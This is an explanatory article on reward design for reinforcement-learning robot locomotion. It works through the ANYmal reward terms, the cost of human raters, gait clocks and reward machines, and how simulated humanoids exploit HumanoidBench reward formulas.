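# Reward design for learned robot policies when no human judges the behaviour

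## What does it mean to train a robot on a reward function alone?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, a formula called the reward function scores its behaviour, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Robotics researchers use this method for tasks that are hard to program by hand, such as walking on legs. They mostly train the program in a physics simulator, where falls can't damage a real robot. Someone still has to write the reward function, and this work is called reward design.

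Training a robot on a reward function alone is attractive because rating a solution takes less knowledge than producing one. Most engineers could tell whether a four-legged robot had reached the top of a staircase, but few could write down the joint angles, fifty times a second, that would get it there. Roy (2024) notes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a program that does not copy its designer can also become better at the task than the designer.

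### One robot and its copies

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal to cross slopes, stairs and scattered obstacles while following a commanded speed and direction. The same cycle runs fifty times per simulated second. The policy, a neural network, receives an observation made up of the body's velocity, the direction of gravity, the positions and velocities of the joints, the previous action, the command, and 108 measurements of the ground around the robot. It outputs an action, which here is a target position for every joint. A simple motor controller converts the targets into torques, and the simulator computes the resulting motion. The reward function then computes a single number from the result, in this case a weighted sum of nine terms. The main terms reward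 the robot for matching the commanded velocity.

The cycle repeats until the robot's body hits something or 20 seconds have passed. Then the simulator resets the robot and starts a new episode.

One reward on its own is a poor guide to walking. A lunge forward may score well now and put the robot on the ground half a second later. Training therefore maximises the return, a sum of all future rewards in which later ones count for less. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as

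$$G_t = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,k-1}\, r_{t+k}$$

where $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps after time $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. At $\gamma = 0$ only the very next reward matters, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1 the distant future weighs more. Rudin and colleagues used 0.99. At fifty steps a second, a reward that arrives one second later then counts for about 0.61 of an immediate one, and a reward five seconds later for about 0.08. A walking policy trained this way is tuned to the next few seconds, and consequences that take much longer to arrive hardly register.

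The policy learns in rounds. In each round, the robot acts for a short time under a fixed policy, with some randomness in its actions so that it tries things it would not otherwise do. A second network, the critic, estimates how much return to expect from each situation. The algorithm then changes the policy's weights to make actions that turned out better than the critic's estimate more likely, and those that turned out worse less likely. The next round starts with the updated policy.

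One robot would need a very long time to learn like this, so Rudin and colleagues simulated 4,096 copies on a single graphics card, all running the same policy. Each copy took 24 steps per round, about half a second of walking. The 1,500 rounds of training took under 20 minutes and totalled 147 million steps, which would take a single robot roughly 34 days of walking.

The network never receives an example of good walking. The reward steers what it learns, but so do the rules of training. In the ANYmal training, a fall ended the episode, and a copy of the robot moved to harder ground only after it had walked off the edge of its current patch. Neither rule is a reward term, so *MLREF* (2026), a paper on generating reward functions with language models, slightly overstates the reward's role when it calls the reward the only task-specific signal in training and concludes that the choice of reward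 entirely determines what the policy learns. If the robot, simulator, rules and algorithm are fixed, however, the designer can change only the reward formula.

### The reward and the task metric

After training, Rudin and colleagues commanded the simulated robots to walk forward at 0.75 metres per second and counted how many crossed the terrain without the body touching anything. Nearly all of them succeeded on stairs with steps of up to 20 centimetres. This success rate is a task metric, which the designer uses to judge the trained policy. It is separate from the reward, which has nine terms, none of them for crossing a staircase.

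Training directly on the success rate is impractical, mainly because an untrained policy never succeeds. If every copy of the robot falls over within a second, every copy scores zero, and the algorithm cannot distinguish a promising fall from a hopeless one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives this as the reason for reward shaping, in which designers replace a rare signal of success with a denser one that is easier to learn from. According to the survey, however, the denser signal often rewards things that usually accompany success but have no value in themselves.

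*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) distinguishes fitness from reward and works out how they relate, starting from animals. Evolution selects for reproductive success, which the paper calls fitness, but during its life an animal learns from things like food and pain, which the paper calls reward. The best reward function is then defined as the candidate that gives the highest average fitness, measured over the life of an agent that learns from it.

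Later authors call this the reward design problem. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares automated methods for writing rewards, states it as

$$R^{*} \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\,\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions under consideration and $R$ is one of them. $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ is the policy that the learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ produces when it trains in the environment $M$ on the reward $R$. $F$ is the task metric, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training runs, because two runs with the same reward rarely produce the same policy. The goal is to choose the reward whose trained policy scores best on the metric on average.

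The formula contains one search inside another. In the inner search, the algorithm looks for a policy with a high return, without using the metric. In the outer search, somebody looks for a reward function, and testing each candidate properly requires a full training run.

Singh and colleagues tested whether the best reward is the metric itself, or something close to it, in a simulated grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Their metric, fitness, went up by one for every time step in which the agent was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a value to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

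Rewarding the agent only for being fed, the obvious translation of the metric, did very poorly. The best reward function also penalised thirst slightly, giving a hungry agent −0.05 when it was thirsty and −0.01 when it was not. The size of that gap mattered a great deal. Some other reward functions kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time but still produced low fitness, because they made drinking too valuable. A term that isn't in the metric can therefore improve the result, or worsen it if weighted too heavily. Legged robots are much more complicated than this grid, and their designers have more weights to set.

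The definition also leaves open who or what computes $F$. For ANYmal, a program counted successful crossings. *RDA* (2026) describes a system that designs rewards automatically and replaces $F$ with a score for how well the policy's behaviour matches an instruction, such as text or video. Many designers judge the behaviour by watching it.

### Three places for human judgement

*Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that reinforcement learning always involves people, despite its reputation for autonomy. It divides a project into development, learning, evaluation and deployment, and describes a role for humans in each. This is hard to dispute as a description of how these systems get built, but it means "human in the loop" can cover almost anything. It therefore helps to separate the kinds of judgement that go into the policy before deployment.

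- Before training, a person writes the reward function and thereby decides what will count as good behaviour.
- During training, a person can judge what the robot is doing, and those judgements can change the training signal while the run continues. This person is a human evaluator in the loop.
- After training, a person inspects the finished policy and decides whether to use it, or to go back and revise the reward.

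When a robot is trained without a human evaluator, people still make judgements before and after training, but not during it. Rudin and colleagues chose the nine reward terms and their weights beforehand and examined the resulting gaits afterwards. During training, the formula did all the scoring. The survey of human feedback makes the same distinction. The objective takes shape through a person's responses when there is a human in the loop, but otherwise the designer has to specify it in advance.

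Fast simulation somewhat blurs the distinction between training on a reward function alone and training with human judgement. If a training run takes 20 minutes, an engineer can inspect the policy, edit the reward and start again some twenty times in a working day, greatly influencing how the robot walks. But the reward function stays fixed within each run, so a flaw in it goes uncorrected for millions of steps.

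### Why nobody watches

The usual reason for leaving out a human evaluator is the time it would take to judge the behaviour. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) trained a simulated humanoid on one laptop, running 2,048 copies for 24 steps each per round over about 13,500 rounds. At 50 steps per simulated second, that is about 154 days of simulated movement.

2,048 × 24 × 13,500 = 663,552,000 steps

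663,552,000 ÷ 50 = 13,271,040 seconds, or about 154 days of robot time

Now suppose a person has to judge all of it. A common method is the preference comparison, in which a rater watches two short clips and picks the better one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used clips of one to two seconds, and raters took three to five seconds per answer. At the midpoints of these ranges, each pair covers 3 seconds of robot time and takes a rater 4 seconds to judge.

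13,271,040 ÷ 3 = 4,423,680 pairs

4,423,680 × 4 = 17,694,720 seconds, or about 205 days

That is 205 days without sleep, or 614 eight-hour working days. Training took about 14.2 hours. Any change to the reward that requires retraining from scratch would restart the count.

In practice, nobody would have a person score all of a robot's experience. Christiano and colleagues describe direct human scoring as "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They instead collected human judgements on less than 1% of their robot's experience and trained a second network, a learned reward model, to predict the rest. Bora's humanoid needed almost 3,700 hours, and the 205 days rule out watching all of them, though a person could still watch a sample.

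A rater who worked without a pause through the humanoid's 14.2 hours of training would judge about 12,800 pairs, covering 0.3% of its behaviour. For ANYmal, which trained for 20 minutes, the rater would judge 300 pairs, or 0.03%. Faster simulators reduce the share further because the rater doesn't work any faster. A small sample may still be enough, and Christiano and colleagues succeeded with one. But it requires hiring raters, building a way to show them clips and training an additional network, all for a process that otherwise runs unattended and can finish in 20 minutes. The standard pipeline for legged robots, as Bora describes it, uses no raters. A weighted sum of reward terms scores the behaviour, and an automatic rule raises the difficulty.

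### Proxies and a dragging leg

A reward function for walking is a proxy, which Bora defines as a computable quantity that steers or judges learning in place of a physical target. The target here is a robot that walks the way its designers had in mind. No simulator has a variable for that, so the designer uses the simulator's velocities, torques and contacts to build a reward that should increase as the walking improves.

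Rudin and colleagues report that the policies they trained for the ANYmal robot always learned to trot, although no term in the reward specified a trot. But the trot often had defects, such as a dragging leg or a body carried unreasonably high or low. They adjusted the weights of the reward terms to remove these defects, and the policy was then fit to run on the physical robot.

The dragging leg is a mild case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward function without doing what its designer intended. The robot earns reward for following its commands, and the penalties for dragging the leg in the other reward terms are too small to train the behaviour away. Alternatively, a better gait may have scored higher, but the search got stuck before finding it. We can't tell which happened from the reward alone. The task metric doesn't catch the problem either, because it counts a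 crossing as a success if the body touches nothing, and a robot can do that while dragging a leg.

Roy's general explanation for such failures is that a designer writes the reward with certain situations in mind, but training takes the robot into many others, where the same formula may favour useless or harmful behaviour. The reward is also difficult to fix, because its terms compete with one another and their effects accumulate in ways that are hard to foresee.

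Yet anyone who looked at ANYmal could see that it was dragging a leg. The training algorithm received only the nine reward terms, not that judgement, and it kept improving the score until the run ended. What is lost when only a formula evaluates the behaviour during training, and how much of it can designers recover by writing a better formula beforehand or examining the behaviour more closely afterwards?

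## What does a reward function for walking contain?

In 2021, Rudin and colleagues published the whole reward function for the ANYmal robot, with a formula and a weight for each of the nine terms. Later researchers have borrowed it, and newer walking rewards share its basic structure. The robot earns points for following the command and loses points for moving in ways the designer doesn't want.

### Nine terms

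| Term | Formula | Weight | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward and sideways speed | $\phi(v^*_{xy} - v_{xy})$ | 1 | Defines the task |
| Turning speed | $\phi(\omega^*_z - \omega_z)$ | 0.5 | Defines the task |
| Vertical speed | $-v_z^2$ | 4 | Keeps the body steady |
| Roll and pitch speed | $-\lVert\omega_{xy}\rVert^2$ | 0.05 | Keeps the body steady |
| Joint motion | $-\lVert\ddot q\rVert^2 - \lVert\dot q\rVert^2$ | 0.001 | Smooths motion, protects hardware |
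| Joint torque | $-\lVert\tau\rVert^2$ | 0.00002 | Limits effort, protects hardware |
| Action rate | $-\lVert\dot q^*\rVert^2$ | 0.25 | Smooths motion, protects hardware |
| Collisions | $-n$ | 0.001 | Protects the legs |
| Foot air time | $\sum_f (t_f - 0.5)$ | 2 | Improves the look of the gait |

Here $v$ is the velocity of the robot's body, $\omega$ its rate of rotation, $q$ the joint angles and $\tau$ the joint torques. One dot over a symbol means its rate of change and two dots its acceleration. A star marks a commanded or target value, and the $z$ axis points up. $n$ is the number of collisions, and $t_f$ is the time in seconds that foot $f$ has spent in the air. The function $\phi$ turns an error into a score between 0 and 1:

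$$\phi(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{0.25}\right)$$

The reward function multiplies every weight by the length of a time step, 0.02 seconds, so the weights are in points per second. A robot that followed its commands perfectly and incurred no penalties would earn 1.5 points per second from the two tracking terms, or 30 points in a 20-second episode.

Only the tracking terms depend on the command. Without them, the formula would not favour walking forward over walking backward. Their shape also helps learning, because a robot that moves too slowly still gets part of the score. None of the nine terms is there purely to speed up learning, unlike potential-based shaping, which is an extra reward built to leave the best policy unchanged.

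The two penalties on unwanted body motion discourage the robot from bouncing or rocking as it moves forward. The vertical penalty is crude, though, because Rudin and colleagues used the same reward on all terrain, and the body has to rise on stairs. Their hardest stairs had steps 20 centimetres high and 30 centimetres deep. A robot that climbs them at a commanded forward speed of 0.75 metres per second rises at 0.5 metres per second on average. It therefore loses at least 4 × 0.5² = 1 point per second, which cancels its entire reward for matching the commanded speed. Climbing at 0.45 metres per second would score better, since the robot would gain 0.70 points per second for tracking and lose about 0.36.

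Rudin and colleagues penalise joint motion, torque, action rate and collisions to get smoother, more natural movement. These penalties also protect the hardware, because high torques and abrupt changes of target strain motors and gears. The collision penalty covers contact at the knees and shanks, and feet hitting a vertical surface, but its printed weight is so small that a robot dragging one knee along the ground for a whole episode would lose only 0.02 of a possible 30 points.

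Rudin and colleagues added a term for foot air time because longer steps look better. The term only makes sense if it counts once per step, when the foot lands. If it counted at every instant, each planted foot would subtract 1 point per second, and a robot standing on four feet would lose more than the tracking terms can add.

The same formula worked without changes on an older ANYmal and on one carrying an arm. For the Unitree A1, which weighs a quarter as much, Rudin and colleagues reduced the torque penalty. Cassie, which has two legs, did not learn to walk properly until they added a reward for standing on one foot.

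### Standing, walking and hopping

Suppose the command is to move straight ahead at 1 metre per second. A robot that stands still has an error of 1, and one that walks at 0.8 metres per second has an error of 0.2. The tracking term gives them

$$\exp(-1^2/0.25) = 0.018 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \exp(-0.2^2/0.25) = 0.85$$

Walking at 0.8 metres per second therefore earns most of the available point. The curve is nearly flat between there and the commanded speed, and also near zero. Speeding up from 0 to 0.1 metres per second gains only 0.02 points per second, while speeding up from 0.4 to 0.5 gains 0.13, so an untrained policy's first small movements add little reward. If the command were 0.5 metres per second, standing still would already earn 0.37. Rudin and colleagues drew the commands at random, so some copies of the robot get slower commands and an easier start.

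Penalties also affect the reward, as the table below shows for three ways of responding to the command of 1 metre per second. The speeds and torques are invented for illustration, but the weights are the published ones. The table leaves out the 0.5 that all three robots would also earn for not turning, and the remaining terms.

| | Standing | Walking | Hopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward speed (m/s) | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
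| Typical vertical speed (m/s) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Sum of squared torques | 2,500 | 7,500 | 10,000 |
| Speed tracking | 0.02 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Vertical penalty | 0 | −0.04 | −1.00 |
| Torque penalty | −0.05 | −0.15 | −0.20 |
| **Points per second** | **−0.03** | **0.66** | **−0.20** |

Walking scores highest by a wide margin, and hopping comes last even though the hopping robot matches the commanded speed exactly. Reducing the weight on vertical speed from 4 to 0.2 raises hopping's score to 0.75 and walking's to only 0.70, which makes hopping the best of the three policies. The change happens at a weight of about 0.4, and a designer could cross that threshold without noticing because nothing in the formula marks it.

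If the torque penalty is instead set to ten times its published weight, the robot scores highest by standing still and ignoring the command. Standing scores −0.48, walking −0.69 and hopping −2.00.

Tenfold differences like this do occur between published rewards. *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Policies Using Logical Rules* (DeFazio, Hayamizu and Zhang, 2024) adapts the ANYmal reward for the much lighter A1 and lists a torque weight of 0.0002, ten times the original. The penalty may still be small, because the A1 needs far less torque. The weights on joint acceleration differ much more, at 0.00000025 for the A1 and 0.001 for ANYmal. If each of twelve joints accelerated at 10 radians per second squared, the larger weight would subtract 1.2 points per second from a walking robot's reward, enough to make standing still the better choice. ANYmal did learn to walk, so the printed weight probably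 depends on a unit or scaling that the table of terms doesn't mention. Copying a weight from a paper is therefore risky, even when the formula beside it looks the same.

### Shorter rewards for humanoids

Rewards for two-legged robots came to have more terms than ANYmal's. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) write that traditional rewards often have more than 20 terms, including detailed rules for posture and foot placement. They argue that so many terms are hard to tune and make training brittle. They added a term only if the robot could not do without it, and ended up with fewer than ten.

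Two of these terms reward following the commanded speed and turning rate, as before. Another guides the height of the swinging foot. The robot also gets a small reward for every step it stays up. Penalties discourage a tilted torso, abrupt actions, crossed or splayed feet, and joint angles far from a default pose. The list no longer includes torque, joint acceleration or collisions.

This reward is short for a humanoid but about as long as the ANYmal reward, and more of it concerns posture. Seo and colleagues used a nearly identical reward for two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1. They trained the policies in 15 minutes on one graphics card, with rough ground, random pushes and varied friction, then ran them on the physical robots. This is good evidence that a short reward can be enough, but weaker evidence for their claim that the resulting behaviour is natural, because their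 learning curves for walking show only how well the robot tracks the commanded speed.

The weights also change during training. The penalties start small and grow as the robot stays up for longer, so it can find some way of walking before it has to walk neatly. A rule chosen beforehand makes these changes, so nobody has to watch the robot.

Removing terms is only one way to simplify a reward. Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *STRIDE*, looked at what a robot can measure. Most walking rewards need the velocity of the body. A simulator knows it exactly, while a physical robot needs external cameras or a well-calibrated estimate. An ordinary motion sensor measures acceleration, so they built the reward from that:

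$$r^{\text{acc}} = \frac{a\,(2g - a)}{a_{\max}^2}$$

Here $a$ is the robot's smoothed acceleration and $g$ is the acceleration it would need to reach the commanded speed. The score is highest when $a = g$. It is zero if the robot stands still or accelerates twice as hard as it should, and negative if the robot accelerates the wrong way.

A robot that walks steadily also has an average acceleration of zero, so this term alone would not reward it. A second term therefore rewards the robot for holding its speed, which the robot estimates by adding up its own accelerations. This term divides the speed error by the commanded speed, so once the robot should have reached that speed, standing still earns 0.018 whatever the command. The ANYmal formula would give 0.37 for standing still at a commanded speed of 0.5 metres per second.

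In simulation, the G1 and the T1 learned to walk in every run after 12 to 14 minutes of a single robot's experience. A robot counted as walking if it stayed up for most of an episode and averaged at least 0.4 metres per second when commanded to walk at 0.5. After 83 minutes of experience, the final policies walked at 0.48 metres per second. Bohlinger and Peters have not yet tried this on hardware. The simulated sensor had no noise, and they expect errors in the speed estimate to build up on a real robot and distort the reward.

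### Why a gait needs a memory

None of these rewards prescribes a gait, so the robot may learn an ugly one. In *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion*, Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot, Barkour, with several such rewards. Two of the policies followed every command from 0.3 to 2.1 metres per second without falling, but they used the same bounding gait at every speed. At 0.3 metres per second the robot moved its legs far too fast and its body bobbed up and down, yet it still scored 100% for tracking the command.

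The obvious remedy is a reward term for the gait, but a term based only on the robot's state at a single instant can't enforce a trot, in which the two diagonal pairs of legs swing forward in turn. If a designer rewarded the robot whenever exactly one diagonal pair was in the air, the robot could collect the reward by hopping repeatedly on the same two feet, because its state at that instant doesn't show which pair swung last.

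A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action. DeFazio and colleagues point out that a reward for a sequence of foot contacts is not Markovian. The policy could receive the whole recent history as input, but at 50 steps per second that history is long, and the policy would have to learn which parts matter.

One solution is to give the robot a clock. Siekmann, Godse and colleagues (2020), in *Sim-to-Real Learning of All Common Bipedal Gaits via Periodic Reward Composition*, did this for Cassie. The clock runs from 0 to 1 and starts again. Each foot has a swing phase, when it should be in the air, and a stance phase, when it should be planted. For one foot the reward is

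$$R_{\text{foot}} = -\,I_{\text{swing}}(\varphi)\, q_{\text{force}} \;-\; I_{\text{stance}}(\varphi)\, q_{\text{speed}}$$

where $\varphi$ is the time on the clock. $I_{\text{swing}}$ is 1 during the swing phase and 0 otherwise, and $I_{\text{stance}}$ is the reverse. (In practice the change from one to the other is gradual, which made learning more stable.) $q_{\text{force}}$ measures how hard the foot presses on the ground and $q_{\text{speed}}$ how fast it moves, both on a scale from 0 to 1. So the foot must not press on the ground while it should be swinging, and must not move while it should be planted. The formula leaves the path of the foot through the air open, unlike a reference motion, which the robot has to copy.

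In walking, the two feet follow the same programme half a cycle apart. If the offset is zero, both feet swing together and the robot hops. Galloping uses an offset between zero and half a cycle, and skipping needs four phases per cycle instead of two.

Suppose Cassie's left foot is moving through the air while its right foot is planted. This incurs no penalty in one half of the walking cycle, but it incurs both penalties in the other half, when the left foot should be still and the right foot should carry no weight. A policy without a clock input couldn't distinguish the two cases, so Siekmann and colleagues provided the clock as two sine waves, one per foot.

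Policies trained for a single gait learned it reliably and worked on the physical robot, but one policy for several gaits was harder to train. When commanded to hop, it sometimes walked with a limp or stuttered from foot to foot, and Siekmann and colleagues had to add a penalty for feet too far apart. In the final version, the gait terms have a weight of 0.4 and the terms for following commands 0.3, so the style of movement counts for more than the speed.

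In *Symmetry-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Versatile Quadrupedal Gait Generation*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2024) extended the clock to the four legs of a small robot called Bittle. It learned to trot, bound, half-bound and gallop, depending on the timing offsets between its legs. The researchers also penalised differences between the joint angles of legs that should move together, because policies with too few constraints tended to overuse some legs and neglect others.

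DeFazio and colleagues replaced the clock with a reward machine, a small diagram of states that tracks the robot's progress through a sequence. For a trot, it has two states, which record which diagonal pair of feet was last in the air. The machine changes state only when the other pair, and no other foot, leaves the ground. At that step, the robot's ordinary walking reward is multiplied by 1,000. The policy receives the machine's state as an input, so it doesn't need a longer history.

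This specifies the order of the steps but not their timing. The robot could collect more bonuses by stepping faster, so DeFazio and colleagues added a minimum time between changes of state and a timer that the policy could read. With these additions, the A1 learned six gaits, two of them new, and performed them on hardware. Versions trained without access to the machine's state learned more slowly, especially for gaits with complicated footfalls.

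Atasever and colleagues instead computed the reward over a sliding window of up to 30 time steps, or 0.6 seconds, and scored the robot by its worst moment in the window. Even prescribing gaits for different speeds gave mixed results. One policy followed every speed command and bounded at high speed as intended, but it didn't produce the prescribed gait at several lower speeds.

The same difficulty appears when humans supply the judgements. In *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023), people compared clips of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to teach it a double backflip. Hopper looks the same upside down in its first rotation as in its second, but it should land after the second. It learned the trick from 300 human answers when the learned reward model took the preceding movement into account, but failed when the reward model had no memory. This was a demonstration of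 one behaviour, without a success rate over many runs, but the need to count rotations is a convincing explanation. Christiano and colleagues had already used a memoryless reward to teach a single backflip, which requires no counting.

A robot with a rotation counter among its inputs might have managed with the simpler reward. The clock and the reward machine work in the same way, by adding the relevant piece of history to the state. If the designer can't or doesn't do this, some tasks are out of reach for any choice of weights. Here is a small example. A robot crosses two stepping stones and may land on each with its left or right foot. The designer doesn't mind which foot it uses, provided that it uses the same one both times. Let $a_L$ and $a_R$ be the rewards for landing on the first stone with the left or right foot, and $b_L$ and $b_R$ those for the second. Then

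$$(a_L + b_L) + (a_R + b_R) = (a_L + b_R) + (a_R + b_L)$$

The left side is the total score of the two acceptable crossings, and the right side is the total score of the two unacceptable ones. These totals are equal whatever the numbers, so the acceptable crossings can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones. Including the foot used on the first stone in the robot's state solves the problem, because the reward on the second stone can then depend on which foot that was.

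In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel and colleagues (2021) considered three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of stretches of behaviour. For each, they proved that there are tasks no Markovian reward can express. They also gave efficient algorithms that check whether a Markovian reward can express a given task and, if so, construct one.

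*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses a counterexample in which two policies differ only in what they would do in a situation that neither ever reaches. Both earn the same return whatever the reward function, so no reward function can rank one above the other. A designer might well care about the difference, for instance if it affects how a robot would react to a shove. Rudin and colleagues dealt with this outside the reward, by pushing the simulated robots every ten seconds.

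The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states that the designer knows exactly, and a legged robot's environment does not meet these conditions. It also covers only which policies score highest, not whether training would find them. For walking, designers can often avoid the limit in practice by using the clock or the reward machine, but they must decide in advance which part of the past matters.

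### The parts of the task outside the reward

A reward of 1 point at every step, whatever the robot does, contains no information about walking, but a robot could still learn to balance from it if the episode ends when the robot falls. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that stays up indefinitely gets a return of 100, and one that falls after a second gets about 39. If the reward is −1 per step instead, those returns become −100 and about −39, so the robot would learn to fall as soon as it can. If falls didn't end the episode, the robot would learn nothing from either reward.

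Christiano and colleagues tested whether a robot could learn from human comparisons alone. The standard versions of their simulated tasks ended an episode early when the robot fell over. They removed this rule because it would have given the robot information about the task that didn't come from the human comparisons.

Designers who train on a reward function have no reason to be so strict, and they use termination conditions freely. DeFazio and colleagues went further than the ANYmal training and ended an episode when any part other than a foot touched the ground, when a joint exceeded its limits, or when the body sank below 25 centimetres. Their version of the ANYmal reward has no collision penalty and hardly needs one, because the simulator ends the episode if the robot crawls.

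Such rules work only if staying up earns a positive reward. With the tenfold torque penalty from the earlier example, walking loses 0.19 points per second even after the 0.5 for not turning, so a robot that fell over immediately would score higher. Several of the rewards above guard against this. Seo and colleagues reward the robot for each step it stays up. Ding and colleagues add 1 at every step and raise any negative total to zero, although the reason they give is faster learning. Bohlinger and Peters subtract 2 points for a fall, as much as the robot would earn by holding its speed perfectly for 0.4 seconds.

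A robot that is still walking when the 20 seconds run out has not failed, but a naive program would treat the cut-off like a fall and count all future rewards as lost. Rudin and colleagues instead added the critic's estimate of the future return at that point, which raised the total reward by roughly 10% to 20%.

The designer also supplies part of the solution by choosing a default pose. Siekmann and colleagues set up Cassie's controls so that an output of all zeros produced a neutral standing position, and the network learned corrections to that pose instead of learning to stand from scratch. Seo and colleagues also penalized straying far from a default pose, which put the designer's idea of good posture into the reward. They set the commanded speed to zero a fifth of the time because otherwise the robot would never learn to stand still.

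Terrain can replace reward terms. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) trained simulated bodies on courses with varied obstacles, using a simple reward based on forward progress. The bodies learned to run, jump, crouch and turn, though the reward had no term for any of these. ANYmal's training moved successful copies to harder ground, and moved a copy back to easier ground if it covered less than half the distance its command required. No reward term measures distance travelled, so this rule added a second criterion for success during training.

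*Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) systematically examines choices of this kind, including the states in which episodes start, the rules for ending them, the control frequency, the torque limits and the form of the actions. It concludes that these choices strongly affect whether learning succeeds and help explain why many reinforcement learning results are so brittle.

In recent experiments, Bohlinger and Peters kept their reward the same but varied the stiffness of the joint controllers and the use of mirroring, in which the algorithm also learns from a left-right reflection of the robot's experience. Seo and colleagues use mirroring to encourage a symmetrical gait. With stiff joints and mirroring, the robot learned to walk in all four runs, after about 13 minutes of experience and around 440 falls per run. With softer joints and no mirroring, it learned to walk within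 83 minutes in only five of ten runs, and fell more than 2,000 times on average.

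## What does the robot learn when the reward leaves something out?

A robot can collect most of the reward for walking while doing something few people would call walking. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that very different behaviours earn similar scores in the walking and crawling tasks of *HumanoidBench* (Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a set of 27 simulated tasks for humanoid robots. Rewards also fail when they have no term for a joint, when a term changes too little near its target, or when the simulator models the physics incorrectly. Each of these faults needs a different repair.

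### Several behaviours, one score

In the walking task, a Unitree H1, a full-size humanoid, should move forward at close to 1 metre per second without falling. The reward multiplies four scores:

$$R = \text{height} \times \text{upright} \times e \times \mathrm{tol}\big(v_x,\,(1,\infty),\,1\big)$$

The last factor scores the forward speed $v_x$ with the tolerance function from *dm_control* (2020), a software package for simulated control tasks. The function returns 1 when a quantity lies within the range in brackets. Outside the range it falls smoothly, reaching a low preset value at a distance called the margin, which is 1 here. Any speed of at least 1 metre per second therefore scores 1, and standing still scores the low preset value. The height and upright factors use the same function. The height factor is 1 when the robot's head is at least 1.65 metres above the ground, and the upright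 factor is 1 when its torso leans no more than about 26 degrees.

The remaining factor, $e$, lowers the score when the motors work hard:

$$e = 0.2\,\Big(4 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{tol}\big(u_i,\,(0,0),\,10\big)\Big)$$

Here $u_i$ is the input to motor $i$ and $n$ is the number of motors. The tolerance function never goes below 0, so $e$ lies between 0.8 and 1. A robot that drives every motor as hard as it can therefore loses at most a fifth of its reward. If it stays upright and moves fast enough, it still collects at least 0.8 points per step, or 800 over a full episode of 1,000 steps. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* counts 700 as success. A calm walk could score up to 1,000, so the formula favours calm walking only slightly. The formula has no factor for how the legs alternate or what the arms do.

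The paper compared human ratings with scores for 67 learned policies on the walking and crawling tasks. Nine exceeded 75% of the reference reward, the paper's name for the reward function that comes with a benchmark. Raters watched videos of these nine and judged all of them unnatural. The example videos show robots thrashing their limbs. The raters were two of the paper's authors, who knew the study's purpose. That would matter if the judgements had been close, but 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings on the two humanoid tasks were the lowest on the scale.

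These nine policies alone don't prove that the HumanoidBench formulas are at fault. The policies trained on rewards written by language models, and the thrashing could have come from those rewards or from the learning algorithm. The researchers used the HumanoidBench formulas to score the results and, in some of the methods, to choose between candidates. To test the formulas separately, they also wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backward and the other rocked in place, and both got scores comparable to those of the nine. Neither policy was trained, so at least part of the fault lies in the HumanoidBench formulas.

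Sferrazza and colleagues describe $v_x$ in one place as speed in a fixed direction in the world and in another as speed relative to the robot's body. The second definition would give a robot that hops backward almost no reward, so its high score suggests that the software uses the first. Under that definition, the robot can earn the reward whichever way it faces.

Rocking in place makes more sense under the crawling reward, which adds most of its scores instead of multiplying them:

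$$R = \text{tunnel} \times (0.1\,e + 0.25\,\text{low} + 0.25\,\text{orientation} + 0.4\,\text{speed})$$

The tunnel factor is 1 inside the tunnel the robot should crawl through and 0 outside it. The "low" and "orientation" terms score a crawling posture. A robot that gets down on the ground and stays there earns up to 0.6 points per step, or close to 600 per episode. For the human ratings, the researchers divided each return by 700. If the 75% mark uses the same scale, it equals 525 points, and a motionless robot could pass it.

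Rocking back and forth can earn even more than keeping still. The speed score rises when the robot moves forward but can't fall below zero when it moves back. A robot that spent half its time lunging forward at 1 metre per second and half sliding back to where it started would earn the full 0.4 for speed half the time. That adds 0.2 on average, for a total of up to 0.8.

*dm_control* points out that averaging and multiplying reward terms both keep the score between 0 and 1. But in an average, good posture can make up for not moving, while in a product, any term near zero brings the whole score close to zero. In another HumanoidBench task, the robot should walk through a forest of thin poles. Half of the reward is for standing stably, so a robot can collect that half without ever entering the forest.

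*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also has its own task metric for walking and crawling, the average forward speed as a fraction of the target speed. Rocking in place scores about zero because the forward and backward movements cancel, but the backward-facing hop still scores well.

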